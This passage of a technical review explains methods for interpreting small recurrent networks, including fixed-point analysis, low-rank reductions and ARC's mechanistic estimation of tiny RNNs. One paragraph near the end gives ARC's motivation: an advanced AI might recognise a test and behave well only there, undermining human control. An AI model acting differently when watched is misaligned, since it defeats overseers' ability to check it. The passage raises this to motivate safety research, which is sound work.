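They also trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves of 51 different frequencies, depending on a constant input. Each wave had a fixed point at its centre with two unstable directions, and the frequency computed from the eigenvalues of the linear approximation there closely matched the target. This match was not guaranteed, because the hidden state circles far from the fixed point. But the linear model gets only the frequency right. Its oscillations grow without limit, so the size of the wave depends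 on the nonlinearity that the model leaves out.

To remember graded values, a network needs slow points, where its state changes very little. One network of 100 units learned to output the average of the last two pulses it had received. The pulses could have any strength, so the network had to store two numbers. It had only two fixed points, but it also had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, and at each of them the state decayed quickly in all but two directions. The sheet stored the two numbers for the length of a trial, about 30 seconds of simulated time, although the stored values slowly drifted.

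Sussillo and Barak tested the approximation by replacing this network with a series of linear models, always using the one at the nearest of 2,000 slow points, and comparing the result with the original after a single pulse. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous pulse into the older slot. These are typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27 for values of order 1, so the linear models store new values well but shift old ones rather badly.

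Later work applied the method to text. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) analysed networks that classify reviews as positive or negative, including an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, and found a line of approximate fixed points along which the network can keep a running score. Researchers still use such points to measure memory. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), for instance, takes the 100 slowest points from each memory period of a task and averages their largest eigenvalues. That average indicates how long a network could hold information near those points, but not what information it holds.

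### Errors that build up

*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) describes two weaknesses of the standard method. The method does not specify which fixed point to use for a given hidden state, so researchers usually choose the nearest. Also, when the chain of linear models runs by itself for many steps, its errors accumulate until its path diverges from the network's.

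Researchers therefore often test the linear models one step at a time, restarting from the network's true state at every step so that errors don't accumulate. Smith and colleagues note that the work on sentiment did this. It is a much weaker test, especially for memory. In the latch, a slope of 0.17 quickly removes any error, but a direction that stores a graded value has an eigenvalue close to 1, so errors there add up. The Hartman-Grobman theorem guarantees that a network behaves qualitatively like its linear model near a fixed point, but only if no eigenvalue has an absolute value of exactly 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a perfect graded memory, which needs such an eigenvalue. Smith and colleagues say that this has not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

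One approach is to train the RNN and its linear approximation together. An auxiliary network takes the current state and outputs the point to linearise around. The training loss penalises both models for errors on the task, for differences between their states, and for linearising around points that are far from fixed points.

Smith and colleagues trained a linear model jointly with a 100-unit GRU on the three-bit memory task. The linear model could then run through whole trials unaided, with much less error than the standard method made over single steps. But joint training also changed the GRU, which now stored the bits in eight fixed points that were only marginally stable, a different arrangement from the one in a GRU trained alone. When they started joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU, that network moved to the new arrangement as well.

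The copy is therefore faithful to a network that joint training has made easier to copy. It can still help explain ordinarily trained networks if joint training doesn't change the solution, which seems to be true of a second task. In that task, a simple RNN with 128 units had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, depending on a cue. With or without joint training, it stored the total along one line of fixed points for each cue. To find out whether joint training changes the solution, a researcher has to train the network both ways and compare.

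### Many units, few directions

Fixed-point analysis simplifies the update but keeps every unit. Low-rank networks have a simpler recurrent matrix instead. The simplest case is a matrix of rank one, which we can write as a column of numbers m times a row of numbers n. The matrix then turns the previous state h into m × (n · h), so that state can influence the next one only through the single number κ = n · h. With no offset, the whole network reduces to

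κ_t = n · tanh(m κ_{t-1} + U x_t)

For example, suppose a network has 100 units, each with a sign s of either +1 or -1. Each unit's entry in m is 2s, its entry in n is s/100 and its input weight is 4s. All the units then have the same output apart from the sign, and the equation becomes κ_t = tanh(2(κ_{t-1} + 2x_t)). This is the same latch, now in a network with 10,000 recurrent weights. The reduction is exact and involves no linear approximation. A matrix of rank two leaves two numbers like κ, and a matrix of rank r leaves r.

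Francesca Mastrogiuseppe and Srdjan Ostojic showed in 2018 that low-rank networks can solve many of the tasks neuroscientists study. But researchers imposed the low rank on these networks. *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (Krause, Cook and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the lessons from them apply to RNNs trained without that constraint.

Krause and colleagues trained 20 networks of 100 tanh units on each of two tasks: adding up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected, and producing sine waves. More than 95% of the variation in the hidden states lay within fewer than ten directions, but the recurrent matrix had a high rank. To see how much of the matrix was necessary, they split it into 100 rank-one pieces (its singular value decomposition) and kept only the largest ones. One network needed 88 pieces for the signal task, and another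 needed 86 for the sine waves.

Adding a piece could also make performance worse. One network did well with 60 pieces, but with 61 it gave the same answer on two kinds of trial that need opposite answers. The extra piece changed the update only slightly, but did so where these trials begin, and the hidden state never returned to its correct path. So the size of a piece is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

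Operative dimensions rank directions by their effect on the update instead. Take a direction a, of length 1, and remove it from everything the recurrent matrix W can produce:

Ŵ = W - a(aᵀW)

Krause and colleagues measure how far removing a direction moves the network's next state. At a given state, the most operative direction is the one whose removal moves the next state most. They repeat this at more than 100 states along the network's average paths and extract the main directions from the results.

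If r is the vector of unit outputs, removing the direction a subtracts the component of the recurrent input W r along a. This change is greatest when a points along W r, and it is zero at that state when a is at right angles to W r. The operative dimensions are therefore the main directions of the recurrent input that the network receives during the task. Krause and colleagues define a second set in a similar way, for the directions of the unit outputs that W acts on.

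| Task | Largest pieces needed (one network) | Operative directions needed, output of W | Operative directions needed, input to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the selected signal | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine waves | 86 | 29 | 41 |

"Needed" is a fairly loose standard, because Krause and colleagues count performance as preserved if the error is at most four times that of the full network. But they also compared hidden states and found that, as they added directions, the reduced networks closely followed the paths of the full ones. This makes the reduced matrix a better copy than one that matches only the outputs.

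The reduction discards W's effect on states that the network did not visit. When Krause and colleagues chose the states at random instead of along the network's paths, the same number of directions worked much worse. Directions computed from trials with one cue also performed poorly on trials with the other cue, although directions computed from trials with one answer worked fairly well for the opposite answer. Harder tasks require more directions, as when the networks had to produce several sine waves at once.

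The lessons of low-rank networks therefore partly carry over to unconstrained networks, which can work with far fewer directions than their matrices contain. But somebody still has to work out what these networks' 15 or 29 numbers mean and how they interact, whereas the 100-unit latch has only one number to interpret.

Another way to look for a low rank is to examine only what training changed. The trained matrix is the sum of the random starting matrix and the learned change. Krause and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Friedrich Schuessler and colleagues, *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, for the finding that the learned change has a low rank. The random part has a high rank, so the sum does too, which helps to explain why 88 of the largest pieces were necessary. Truncating only the learned change, unlike truncating the whole matrix, keeps all the random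 starting weights. If the network still works, training needed to alter only a few directions, but the network may also rely on the random weights in many others.

### Letting the input choose the matrix

Instead of approximating a nonlinear network, researchers can train one that is easy to analyse from the start. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, work first released in 2016, removed the activation function from the update and gave each input symbol x its own matrix and offset:

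h_t = W_x h_{t-1} + b_x

This network (ISAN) can do more than a linear network with one fixed matrix, because a later symbol can change what earlier symbols contribute to the hidden state. For example, an ISAN can track parity by flipping the sign of a single unit at every 1. With a fixed matrix, the hidden state is a sum of separate terms, one for each symbol, and a later symbol cannot change the term of an earlier one.

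Because every step is linear once the input characters are known, Foerster and colleagues can divide a prediction exactly into contributions from earlier characters. After "annual reve", their network predicts n, as in "revenue". If they remove the contributions from "annual", it predicts r, as in "reverse". An ordinary RNN's predictions can't be divided this way, because its nonlinear activation function makes the effect of each character depend on the state before it.

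On text from Wikipedia, the largest ISAN needed 1.58 bits to encode each character, while a simple RNN, GRU and LSTM of the same size each needed 1.59. Fully linear networks without switching needed 3.1. With only 80,000 parameters, the ISAN needed 1.92 bits and the other three needed 1.83 to 1.88. On a larger collection of news text, the ISAN needed 1.36 bits, compared with 1.1 for an LSTM of similar size. It also did worse than an LSTM when the inputs were pairs of characters, perhaps because using a separate matrix for each of 729 pairs leaves few parameters for each matrix.

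Foerster and colleagues fully explained a 35-unit ISAN that tracks the nesting depth of two kinds of brackets, up to five levels. Because an ISAN has no activation function acting on each unit separately, they could rewrite the hidden state in new coordinates without changing what the network does. Each kind of bracket then has six coordinates, one for each depth from 0 to 5, and a 1 marks the current depth. An opening bracket moves the 1 up a place, and a closing bracket moves it down. Another 12 coordinates hold the depths from the previous step, because the task requires the answer one step late. The remaining 11 have no noticeable effect.

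These explanations are exact for the ISAN, but an LSTM that predicts text equally well can work differently inside. Foerster and colleagues found one sign of such differences between networks: the ISAN spread its activity much more evenly over the available directions than simple RNNs and GRUs did.

### How much nonlinearity does a task need?

An almost-linear RNN lets researchers adjust the amount of nonlinearity. Most of its units are linear, and the remaining P units use ReLU. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so the network's state space divides into at most 2^P regions, each with one linear update. Unlike the linear approximations from fixed-point analysis, these updates are exact, and it is always clear which one applies.

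In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (2026, first released in 2025), Brenner and Koppe varied P on a range of tasks.

| Task | No nonlinear units | With nonlinear units |
|---|---|---|
| Judge film reviews | About as good as with 100 | Little or no gain |
| Recognise digits, pixel by pixel | Slightly less accurate | Modest gain, best at an intermediate number |
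| Repeat eight symbols after 200 steps | Better than chance, but inaccurate | Often perfect with one |
| Add two marked numbers in a long list | Impossible | Error far lower with one |
| Respond to a stimulus according to an earlier cue | Chance | Almost perfect with one |
| Eleven cognitive tasks in one network | Solves two | One helps on almost all |
| Translate commands into actions | 20-30% correct | Over 99.9% with 32 of 128 in each half of the network |

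A linear network is enough for the film reviews because the task only requires a running total. The trained network had one eigenvalue near 1, and 98% of its activity lay along a single direction, which agrees with the earlier work on sentiment. However, its inputs were pretrained word vectors in which "good" and "bad" were already easy to separate, so much of the language processing happened before the recurrent part began.

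A linear network cannot do tasks in which one input must change the effect of another. Suppose the correct response to a stimulus s is s after one cue and -s after the other. A linear network's output is a multiple of s plus a term that depends on the cue, so the cue can shift the output but cannot reverse the sign of the multiple. Adding one ReLU unit is enough, because the cue can switch it on or off and so select a different linear update. Summing only the marked numbers in a list is difficult for the same reason, since the mark must determine whether a number is added. An ISAN would avoid this difficulty if the mark chose the matrix at that step.

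Brenner and Koppe conclude that memory is often linear and that a few nonlinear units do the switching. Their networks support this for the tasks in the table, but training included an extra term meant to promote both slow and fast changes in the state. That term probably encouraged the slow linear memories they found.

More nonlinearity often made training less stable, and the fully nonlinear networks did worse than the almost-linear ones on several tasks. On the eleven cognitive tasks, networks with a few nonlinear units did clearly better when given only 20 examples of each task, but fully nonlinear networks did best with 500. The almost-linear networks shared regions between related tasks, while the fully nonlinear ones used separate regions for almost every task.

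The best evidence about ordinary networks comes from the adding task, where fully nonlinear networks often moved the average activity of their units far from zero, where a ReLU unit is effectively linear. These networks became partly linear without any restriction on their design. But some of them also split the running total across many regions, so the almost-linear solution does not describe every network that learned the task.

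## How much of a very small trained network can be explained?

Like an almost-linear RNN, a network made entirely of ReLU units is exactly linear within each of its regions. If the network is small enough, we can go through the regions one by one and explain it without any approximation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict the behaviour of AI systems from their weights, has explored how far this approach goes. It released *AlgZoo*, a collection of RNNs and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters, but they have not fully explained the next largest one they have studied closely, which has 432.

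### Finding the second-largest number

Both of these networks belong to a family of RNNs that read n numbers and report the position of the second largest:

h_0 = 0

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W h_t + U x_t)

scores = V h_n

The network has d hidden units and no bias terms. V turns the final hidden state into one score for each of the n input positions, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. U has d entries, W has d² and V has nd, so a network with 16 units and ten inputs has 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 parameters. ARC measures accuracy on inputs drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

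### What ARC accepts as an explanation

ARC requires an explanation of a network's accuracy to let us deduce how accurate the network is from its weights, without running it on a sample of inputs and assuming that the rest are similar. ARC calls the resulting number a mechanistic estimate. Wu (2024) posed an earlier version of this problem in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, for a transformer trained to output the largest of several whole numbers.

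The ban on sampling also applies to the network's parts. In a 2026 personal overview of ARC's work, a researcher there gives the example of two neurons that are correlated on 100 sampled inputs. A mechanistic estimate can't assume from those samples that the neurons are correlated in general, because the correlation has to follow from the weights. The researcher also acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

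Some mechanistic estimates are very poor. For example, for a network that chooses among ten positions, we could guess an accuracy of 10% without looking at the weights. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

One way to test a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If the network's true accuracy is p, the mean squared error of an estimate from N random inputs is p(1 - p)/N. For the 432-parameter network, with p = 0.953, a sample of 1,000 inputs typically gives an error of about 0.7 percentage points. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a competitive mechanistic estimate would have to be about as accurate with 2.9 million multiplications. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced the "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do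 at least as well as sampling if it receives suitable advice about the network.

A single estimate could be close by luck, since a method that always returned 95.3% would be exactly right for this network but wrong for networks with a different accuracy. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then averaging the method's squared error over many noisy versions of the network.

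The other measure, surprise accounting, comes from ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It counts surprise in bits, where an event with a probability of 1 in 2^k counts as k bits. For example, suppose a logic circuit outputs "true" for all 256 settings of its eight inputs. If we expected each output to be a coin flip, the surprise would be 256 bits. If we could deduce the same result from 20 yes-or-no facts about the circuit's gates, each with a 50% chance of being true, the total would be 20 bits.

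The total is the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on plus any surprise that remains about the accuracy once we have the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for instance, takes 10 bits. For a trained network the number of bits is hard to determine, but it can't exceed the number needed to store the weights. The total also depends partly on which expectations we choose to start with, because a positive weight adds one bit of surprise only if we expected positive and negative weights to be equally likely.

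### Ten parameters

The smallest of the three networks that ARC discusses has two hidden units and takes two numbers, x_0 and x_1, as input. Its task is to identify the second largest, which is the smaller of the two. It gets this wrong about one time in 13,000.

ARC first rescales the hidden units, which doesn't change the outputs, so that U becomes (+1, -1). In this form, the entries on the diagonal of W lie between -1 and 0, and the other two are at least 1. If x_0 is positive, only the first unit is active after the first step, and it holds x_0. After the second step, the units hold

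first unit = ReLU(x_1 - a x_0), with a between 0 and 1

second unit = ReLU(c x_0 - x_1), with c at least 1

The first unit favours position 0 and the second favours position 1. If x_1 is greater than c x_0, only the first unit is active and the network answers 0. This is correct, because x_1 is then also greater than x_0. If x_1 is less than a x_0, only the second unit is active, and the answer 1 is correct for a similar reason. Between these two regions lies a wedge where both units are active, and there the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 is

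a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1

The coefficients a_0 and a_1 depend on W and V. The network is right throughout the wedge only if a_0 and a_1 are equal, and in the trained network they agree to about one part in 2,048. A negative x_0 gives three more regions with the same pattern, so there are six in total.

The error rate can be calculated from geometry. In each of the two wedges, the network switches its answer along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, so the line is about 1/4,096 of a radian from the diagonal x_0 = x_1. Together, the wedges make the network wrong over about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of a full circle of 2π. Pairs of independent normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the network should be wrong on about one input in 13,000 (2π × 2,048), which is very close to the measured rate. ARC needed only a few operations to calculate this, whereas sampling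 would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each entry of W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each region outside the wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Four of these bits seem to be counted twice. Outside the wedges, only one unit is active, so the ratio of the two coefficients is an entry of W. The second row of the table already records whether that entry is larger than 1. Counting these four bits only once gives a total of 36 bits.

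The difference hardly matters, because ARC claims only that the total plausibly matches the number of bits of optimisation. ARC argues that most of the total comes from making the coefficients in the wedges nearly equal, which training probably had to do. So the claim of full understanding is less precise than the count makes it seem, but the prediction of the error rate is very strong evidence that the explanation is right.

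### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four hidden units, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. It can have up to 110 regions, compared with six for the smaller network. The sign of x_0 makes two regions, the four units can split each of these into up to five when x_1 arrives, and they can split each of those into up to 11 when x_2 arrives.

By the same calculation, the 432-parameter network could have up to about 4 × 10^31 regions. Many of these may not exist, but there are too many possible regions to check them all. A region-by-region explanation would also fail the test of surprise. At 32 bits per weight, the network takes 13,824 bits to write down, so an explanation that used even one bit per region would be longer than the list of weights once it covered more than 13,824 regions.

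For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. A symmetry is a change, such as swapping two groups of units, that leaves the network unchanged. With a symmetry, one check can cover several regions. Approximate symmetries make the estimate less accurate, so a researcher has to decide which ones are worth using. ARC produced two estimates that use different symmetries and different amounts of computation.

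The estimates roughly match the efficiency of sampling, which is hard to do because sampling such a small network takes very little compute. A run takes about 70 multiplications, and 1,000 runs give the accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than it was for the ten-parameter network, and says only that it "more-or-less" does.

### 432 parameters

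The largest of the three networks has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. Instead of going through its regions, ARC looked for features, meaning quantities that individual neurons represent. The units have numbers from 0 to 15, and after rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turn out to receive almost nothing from the others. Their updates are approximately

neuron 2: new value = ReLU(n2 + n4)

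neuron 4: new value = ReLU(x - n2 - n4)

Here n2 and n4 are the neurons' previous values and x is the current input. To see what they compute, we need the identity

ReLU(a - b) = max(a, b) - b

If a is greater than b, both sides equal a - b, and otherwise both are 0. Now write s for the sum n2 + n4. The new value of neuron 2 is just s, because s is never negative. By the identity, the new value of neuron 4 is max(x, s) - s. The new sum is therefore

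s + max(x, s) - s = max(x, s)

The sum of neurons 2 and 4 starts at 0 and at each step becomes the larger of itself and the input. It therefore equals the largest input so far, or 0 if no input has been positive. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input exceeded it.

Neurons 6 and 7 build on this pair:

neuron 6: new value = ReLU(n2 - x)

neuron 7: new value = ReLU(n2 + n4 - x)

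The same identity implies that neuron 7 holds the maximum of all inputs so far, minus the latest input. Neuron 6 holds almost the same quantity, but its maximum leaves out the input just before the latest one because n2 is one step out of date. ARC calls this a leave-one-out maximum. The table shows the four neurons' values for the inputs 1, 3, -1, 2, 4, using the idealised weights.

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Maximum so far | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 |
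|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| -1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

After the input -1, neurons 7 and 6 differ by 2, because leaving out the 3 reduces the maximum from 3 to 1. After the input 2, they are equal, because leaving out the -1 makes no difference. The two neurons therefore differ only when the previous input is the largest so far.

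Neuron 1 receives n2 + n4 + n6 - n7 - x. The first two terms add up to the maximum so far, and adding n6 - n7 changes this to the maximum that leaves out one earlier input. After the new input arrives, neuron 1 therefore holds a maximum that leaves out the input from two steps before, again minus the latest input.

Leaving out the largest number in a sequence lowers the maximum to the second largest, while leaving out any other number doesn't change the maximum. The leave-one-out maxima therefore show where the largest number is, but not where the second largest is. For example, the sequences 3, 2, 1 and 3, 1, 2 have the same leave-one-out maxima (2, 3, 3) but different answers, so the network needs more information about the order of its inputs.

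ARC's account covers five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, so they don't separate into small groups that we can study one at a time. The weights also only approximate the whole numbers in these formulas, and the errors grow as neurons build on other neurons. ARC has not worked out how these errors affect the answer. The features are informative, but they have not led to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

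### Hand-built networks that do better

In all three cases, the analysis helped ARC to build a more accurate network by hand.

| Trained network | Its accuracy | Accuracy of the hand-built network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 parameters | About 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 parameters | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 parameters | 95.3% | 99% |

The smallest hand-built network is an idealised version of the trained one. The diagonal entries of its matrix W are -1 and the other two are +1, all within the ranges ARC found in the trained network. With these values, the wedges where both units are active disappear, and the boundary lies exactly on the diagonal. For the inputs 3 and 5, the first unit holds 3 and then 5 - 3 = 2, while the second stays at 0. The scores are 2 and -2, so the network correctly picks position 0. The trained network does nearly the same subtraction, and the small mismatch in its coefficients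 explains its errors.

The hand-built version of the 432-parameter network is less closely related to the original. It uses 22 hidden units to compute all ten leave-one-out maxima, while the trained network has only 16, so the units can't correspond one to one. ARC found no counterpart for most of the trained network's units. The hand-built network's accuracy shows that a network can solve the task well using leave-one-out maxima, but not that the trained network solves it that way.

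The hand-built and trained networks may make errors for different reasons. The features in these formulas never go below 0, so they can't represent the second-largest number if it is negative. With ten inputs, this happens when at most one is positive, which has a probability of 11/1,024 (about 1.1%). That could account for most of the hand-built network's 1% error rate, but the trained network is wrong more than four times as often.

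An improved network is useful, but its higher accuracy is also a sign that the explanation has left something out, because a full explanation of an imperfect network has to cover its mistakes as well as its method. If we used the hand-built network to predict the accuracy of the trained one, we would expect an error rate of 1% instead of 4.7% and miss almost four fifths of the errors. Some of the automata that Wang and colleagues extracted also outperformed the networks they came from. The work on MIPS, the method that rewrites RNNs as programs, used only networks with perfect test accuracy, so this problem did not arise.

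### Attempts by readers

Several readers of ARC's post tried to interpret the 432-parameter network. One commenter studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. These neurons' input from the previous hidden state is roughly a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest number arrived. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the activations (R² = 0.992), though only about 95% on some subsets.

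ARC's description of neuron 6 has the same form. The neuron receives the second-largest number if the largest has only just arrived, and the largest otherwise. The reader's formula extends this to neuron 8, but the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce it and had not worked out how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

Martin Keane made the longest attempt and concentrated on position. After an input arrives, the hidden state follows a spiral, and V converts the angle it has reached into a position. The spiral is much the same whichever of the two largest numbers came first, so the network distinguishes these cases with an offset about a quarter of the spiral's size, which raises the score of one position and lowers that of the other.

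Keane also found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced the accuracy, so an explanation of only five neurons leaves out parts that the network needs. In another experiment, replacing every input except the two largest with 0 raised the accuracy to 100%. Most of the network's errors must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers.

Someone asked in a reply whether Keane could turn this account into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which ReLU units are active at each step when only two inputs are non-zero. Given these active units, every step is linear, and the remaining steps combine into a single matrix, which is different for each pair of positions. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix has a magnitude between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number comes first, and between 1.37 and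 2.91 when the second largest comes first, so the hidden state behaves quite differently in the two cases.

Keane was unsure whether this met ARC's request. It makes the network much easier to analyse, but only for inputs on which the network makes no mistakes. An accuracy estimate based on those inputs alone would be 100%, but the true accuracy is 95.3%. Correcting the estimate would require working out from the weights how often the other eight numbers change the answer.

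### Has anyone met the challenge?

ARC issued a public challenge to find a mechanistic method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as efficiently as random sampling does. Nobody seems to have succeeded. ARC has announced no solution on its blog, and in June 2026 it still described such estimates for trained networks as challenging, "even for tiny models".

ARC has turned to networks with random weights and hopes to later adapt its methods to each step of training. In May 2026, its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that beats sampling for wide feedforward networks, which have no recurrence. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method sometimes matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the computation.

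That success doesn't carry over to the 432-parameter RNN. The method assumes that activations are roughly normally distributed, then corrects for the simplest deviations, but training can make more complicated deviations important. The method also works best in wide networks and breaks down as they get deeper. An RNN that reads ten numbers is like a feedforward network with ten layers, and this one is only 16 units wide.

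Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. In June 2026, ARC launched a contest to improve on its methods for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. The warm-up networks have eight hidden layers. The contestant jamesrahenry wrote in August, in *predicting a network without running*, that running the networks on random inputs and averaging the results was still the leading approach in the first phase. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, calls mechanistic methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

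### Is the standard too strict?

It probably is for most uses of interpretation. Nobody needs a mechanistic estimate of the 432-parameter network's accuracy, because 10,000 test runs measure it to within about 0.2 percentage points. Researchers more often want to know when a network fails or how to improve it. Keane's finding that the smaller numbers cause the errors helps with both, although it comes from an experiment rather than the weights. It would count towards understanding under Sharkey and colleagues' looser definition, which also accepts practical usefulness.

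ARC wants to know whether an advanced AI system would ever undermine human control, and test runs are not enough to establish this. ARC points out that a highly intelligent system might recognise a test and behave well in it. Failures may also be too rare to show up in tests. If a network fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests will almost certainly miss the failure. An estimate deduced from the weights might still reveal the danger.

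In ARC's work on random, untrained feedforward networks, mechanistic estimates of probabilities sometimes had an error of less than 30%, even when the probabilities were 100 times too small to detect by sampling with similar compute. For trained networks, ARC also needs a way to identify the structure that training has added. According to its overview, ARC has not fully understood a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

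The standard is also useful to people who don't share ARC's purpose, because it exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a good description. Even with an R² of 0.992, for example, the remaining error is about 9% as large as the typical variation in the activations. That could easily change the answer when the second- and third-largest numbers are close together, so a researcher who has to predict the error rate must account for it.

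However, a method could meet the standard without helping anyone understand how the network works. ARC wants an algorithm that produces estimates automatically, and says that its approach is perhaps not best described as "interpretability". Such an algorithm might correctly estimate the network's accuracy as 95.3% without showing us how the network finds the second-largest number.

ARC also argues that researchers practically have to understand these networks fully before they can fully understand large language models, which can easily do the same tasks. That is plausible if difficulty grows with size, but very small networks may be unusually hard to interpret for their size. The 432-parameter network has only 16 units for a task on which ARC's solution uses 22, so some of its units may have to serve several functions. Training networks with more units on the same task could test this, by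 showing whether the leave-one-out maxima then appear in separate neurons.

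## What is an explanation worth when the network has only memorised its data?

Each of ARC's networks takes a fixed number of inputs, so an explanation only has to cover sequences of that length. Most RNNs can process sequences of any length, including ones much longer than any in their training data, so an explanation that is correct for every training sequence may still be wrong for longer ones.

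### Fifteen states or two

Suppose we train an RNN to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s, using all 15 strings of up to three symbols, including the empty string. A parity machine with two states, even and odd, classifies them all correctly. So does a prefix tree that memorises them, with one state for each string and the right answer attached to it. After reading a 1 and then a 0, the prefix tree is in the state for 10, whose answer is "odd".

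The two machines can differ once a fourth symbol arrives. The tree ends after three symbols, so the memorising machine must move to a state that the training data don't determine. If it stays where it is, it reports the parity of the first three symbols, which is correct for exactly half of all longer strings. Training data can leave an RNN's behaviour undetermined in the same way, because its update produces a new hidden state for any input, even one that training didn't cover.

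Each of the eight states at the ends of the tree needs a transition for each of two symbols, which leaves 16 transitions open. Each can lead to any of the 15 states, so about 6.6 × 10^18 different machines fit the training data perfectly. Only about one in 68,000 of them gives the correct answer for all longer strings. Those machines also have 15 states, but every open transition happens to lead to a state with the correct answer. A large number of states therefore does not prove memorisation.

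All these machines have the same accuracy on the training data, so we can't use it to tell which of them a network resembles. A complete account of a memorising machine may be little more than a lookup table. The tree itself has nothing to do with parity, because we could fit any of the 32,768 possible labellings of 15 strings by changing the answers attached to its states. If somebody had mislabelled 101 in the training data, the memorising machine would reproduce the mistake while the two-state machine could not, so a researcher who explained how a network arrives at its answer for 101 might only be explaining a labelling error.

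The problem also arises outside discrete tasks. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) describes networks that must delay a response for a set time. Their units activate in sequence during the delay, and training can produce this sequence through either of two mechanisms. In some networks the hidden state follows a cycle, so the sequence starts again after the task ends. In others the hidden state drifts along a set of slow points and comes to rest. Both kinds of network behave alike during the task.

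### From a tree to a rule

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed an RNN as it changed from memorising its training data to computing parity. The network had 100 ReLU units and trained on all strings of up to ten symbols, about 2,000 of them. Training used plain gradient descent with no penalty on large weights, and the initial weights were a tenth of their usual size. The trained network was accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

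After each pass through the data, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton. They recorded the hidden state after every training string and merged two states if the distance between them was below 1% of the hidden states' standard deviation. Merrill and Tsilivis, who also extract automata by merging similar states, had suggested comparing automata from different points in training.

At first, the small random weights gave many strings almost the same hidden state, so the automaton had few states and their outputs were arbitrary. It then grew into a complete tree that fitted the training data. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state. The error on longer strings, which had barely changed until then, dropped suddenly at all lengths. The final automaton still had many more than two states, but standard minimisation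 reduced it to the parity machine.

An explanation of this network made during the tree stage would have been accurate then but soon out of date. The training loss was already close to zero, so it would have shown little sign of the change.

To find out how much data the network needs, van Rossem and Saxe varied the size of the training set and the scale of the initial weights, and tested each network on 30 strings of 100 symbols. Networks with smaller initial weights needed less data. Once there was enough data, accuracy on the long strings jumped from 50%, no better than guessing, to 100%. All the networks had fitted their training data, so the experiment tests the same choice between 15 states and two.

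### Why states merge

Nothing in the training data rewards a network for being right about longer strings, so the merging needs an explanation. Van Rossem and Saxe propose one based on continuity. If two strings have nearby hidden states and should get the same answer, moving one string's state towards the other's can be the fastest way to correct its answer.

They model this for two hidden states at an initial distance d. Training has to make both states give the right outputs after each of the N continuations that the data contain. If the two strings need the same output after every continuation, the squared distance between their states approaches

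A = d² - N × r × s

or zero if A is negative. Here r is how fast the hidden states learn relative to the outputs, and s is how strongly a difference between the states initially affects the outputs. Training can remove an unwanted difference in output by bringing the states together or by making the outputs less sensitive to the gap between them. If the states start close together and many continuations push them in the same direction, they meet before the outputs lose their sensitivity. If the two strings need different outputs after even one continuation, the final distance is always above zero.

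For small initial weights, the condition for a merger becomes roughly

N / G^m > C

where m is the length of the shorter string, G is the factor by which the untrained update shrinks distances, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. Take G = 0.1 and training strings of up to ten symbols. Two strings of length three have 255 possible continuations in the data, so the left side is 255,000. Two strings of length six have only 31, but the left side is 31 million. Longer strings should therefore merge first, and the network may never merge the short ones. The experiment agreed with this: mergers appeared only above a certain string length, which accounts for some of the unnecessary states in the final automaton.

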